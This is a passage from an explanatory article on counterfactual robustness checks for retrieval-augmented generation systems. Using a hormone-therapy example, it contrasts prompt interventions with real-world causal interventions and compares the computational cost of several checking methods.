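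If a system had answered that hormones lower the risk of heart disease, the prompt about poor passages might make it switch from the cohort study to the trial. But the same prompt could make a system that had answered correctly from the trial abandon both the trial and its answer. A changed answer is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the new answer is better.

### Intervening on a prompt and on the world

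*Beyond Semantic Relevance* likens CoRM-RAG's rewriting to Pearl's do-operator and writes the quantity of interest as P(Y | do(X), D), where X is the user's question, D is the retrieved document and Y is the decision. The hormone question is instead about P(disease | do(hormones)).

| | Rewriting the question | Giving women hormones |
|---|---|---|
| What someone sets from outside | The wording | Who takes hormones |
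| What they measure | The model's answer | Heart disease |
| What the result is about | The RAG system | The treatment |

Rewriting a question is an intervention, so it can support causal conclusions about the system. For example, the experiments are good evidence that misleading wording makes models less accurate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also uses Pearl's framework to define how much a retrieved document affects an answer, and argues that trust should depend on whether the output would change without that document.

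Rewriting a question about hormones does not change any woman's health. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* goes further and calls the selected document "a valid causal parent of the correct decision". At most, this means that the document causes the model to give the answer listed in the answer key.

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes interventions on the available evidence from interventions on an action. In its causal model, changing an action leaves anything the action cannot affect unchanged. For example, intervening on someone's hormone use does not change their wealth, but switching from a passage about users to one about non-users does not hold wealth constant.

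Checks on the prompt can still catch false answers without anyone running a trial. If a system answers that hormones lower the risk of heart disease when the question is worded one way, and that they don't when it is worded another, at least one answer must be wrong. The checks can also make explanations more reliable. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on reviewing possible money laundering, a system with counterfactual checks scored 0.76 on whether its explanations changed appropriately when evidence was removed, compared with 0.57 for RAG alone.

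Consistent mistakes are much harder to catch with these checks. In 2001, a system could have answered that hormones protect the heart however someone worded the question. Its citations could have been faithful too, and removing one cohort study would have left many others with the same conclusion.

A more useful check for causal questions would change the passage's description of how the study was done. A developer could edit the cohort passage to say that researchers assigned the women to hormones at random, and leave the results the same. A model that accounts for confounding should then treat the passage as stronger evidence of an effect. This would still be an intervention on the prompt, but it would test whether the model's answer reflects the difference between a cohort study and a trial. CF-RAG, CoRM-RAG and CUE-R don't make this change.

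### The cost of checking

Most of these checks require the system to do more searches or generate more answers.

| Check | Extra work for one question |
|---|---|
| CF-RAG | Three more searches and two more drafts, plus writing the variants and scoring |
| Measuring robustness directly for 100 documents | 500 model calls, with five rewritten questions |
| Predicting robustness with CoRM-RAG | One pass of a reranker over the results |
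| Removing each of five passages separately | 5 more answers |
| Removing every pair of passages as well | 10 more answers |
| Testing every combination of the five | 31 more answers in total |

CF-RAG averaged 2.92 seconds per HotpotQA question, about 1.4 times as long as ordinary RAG. CoRM-RAG is fast because it does most of its computation during training. Causal-Counterfactual RAG has to write and look up an opposite for each possible cause, and Khadilkar and Gupta warn that this could make it too slow for real-time use.

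A developer can run removal tests on a few hundred sample questions to learn how a system behaves, as Jain and Vedam did, rather than on every question users ask. For a high-stakes medical answer, it may be worth removing each cited passage in turn and regenerating the answer before showing it to a doctor. With five citations, that would mean generating six answers instead of one.
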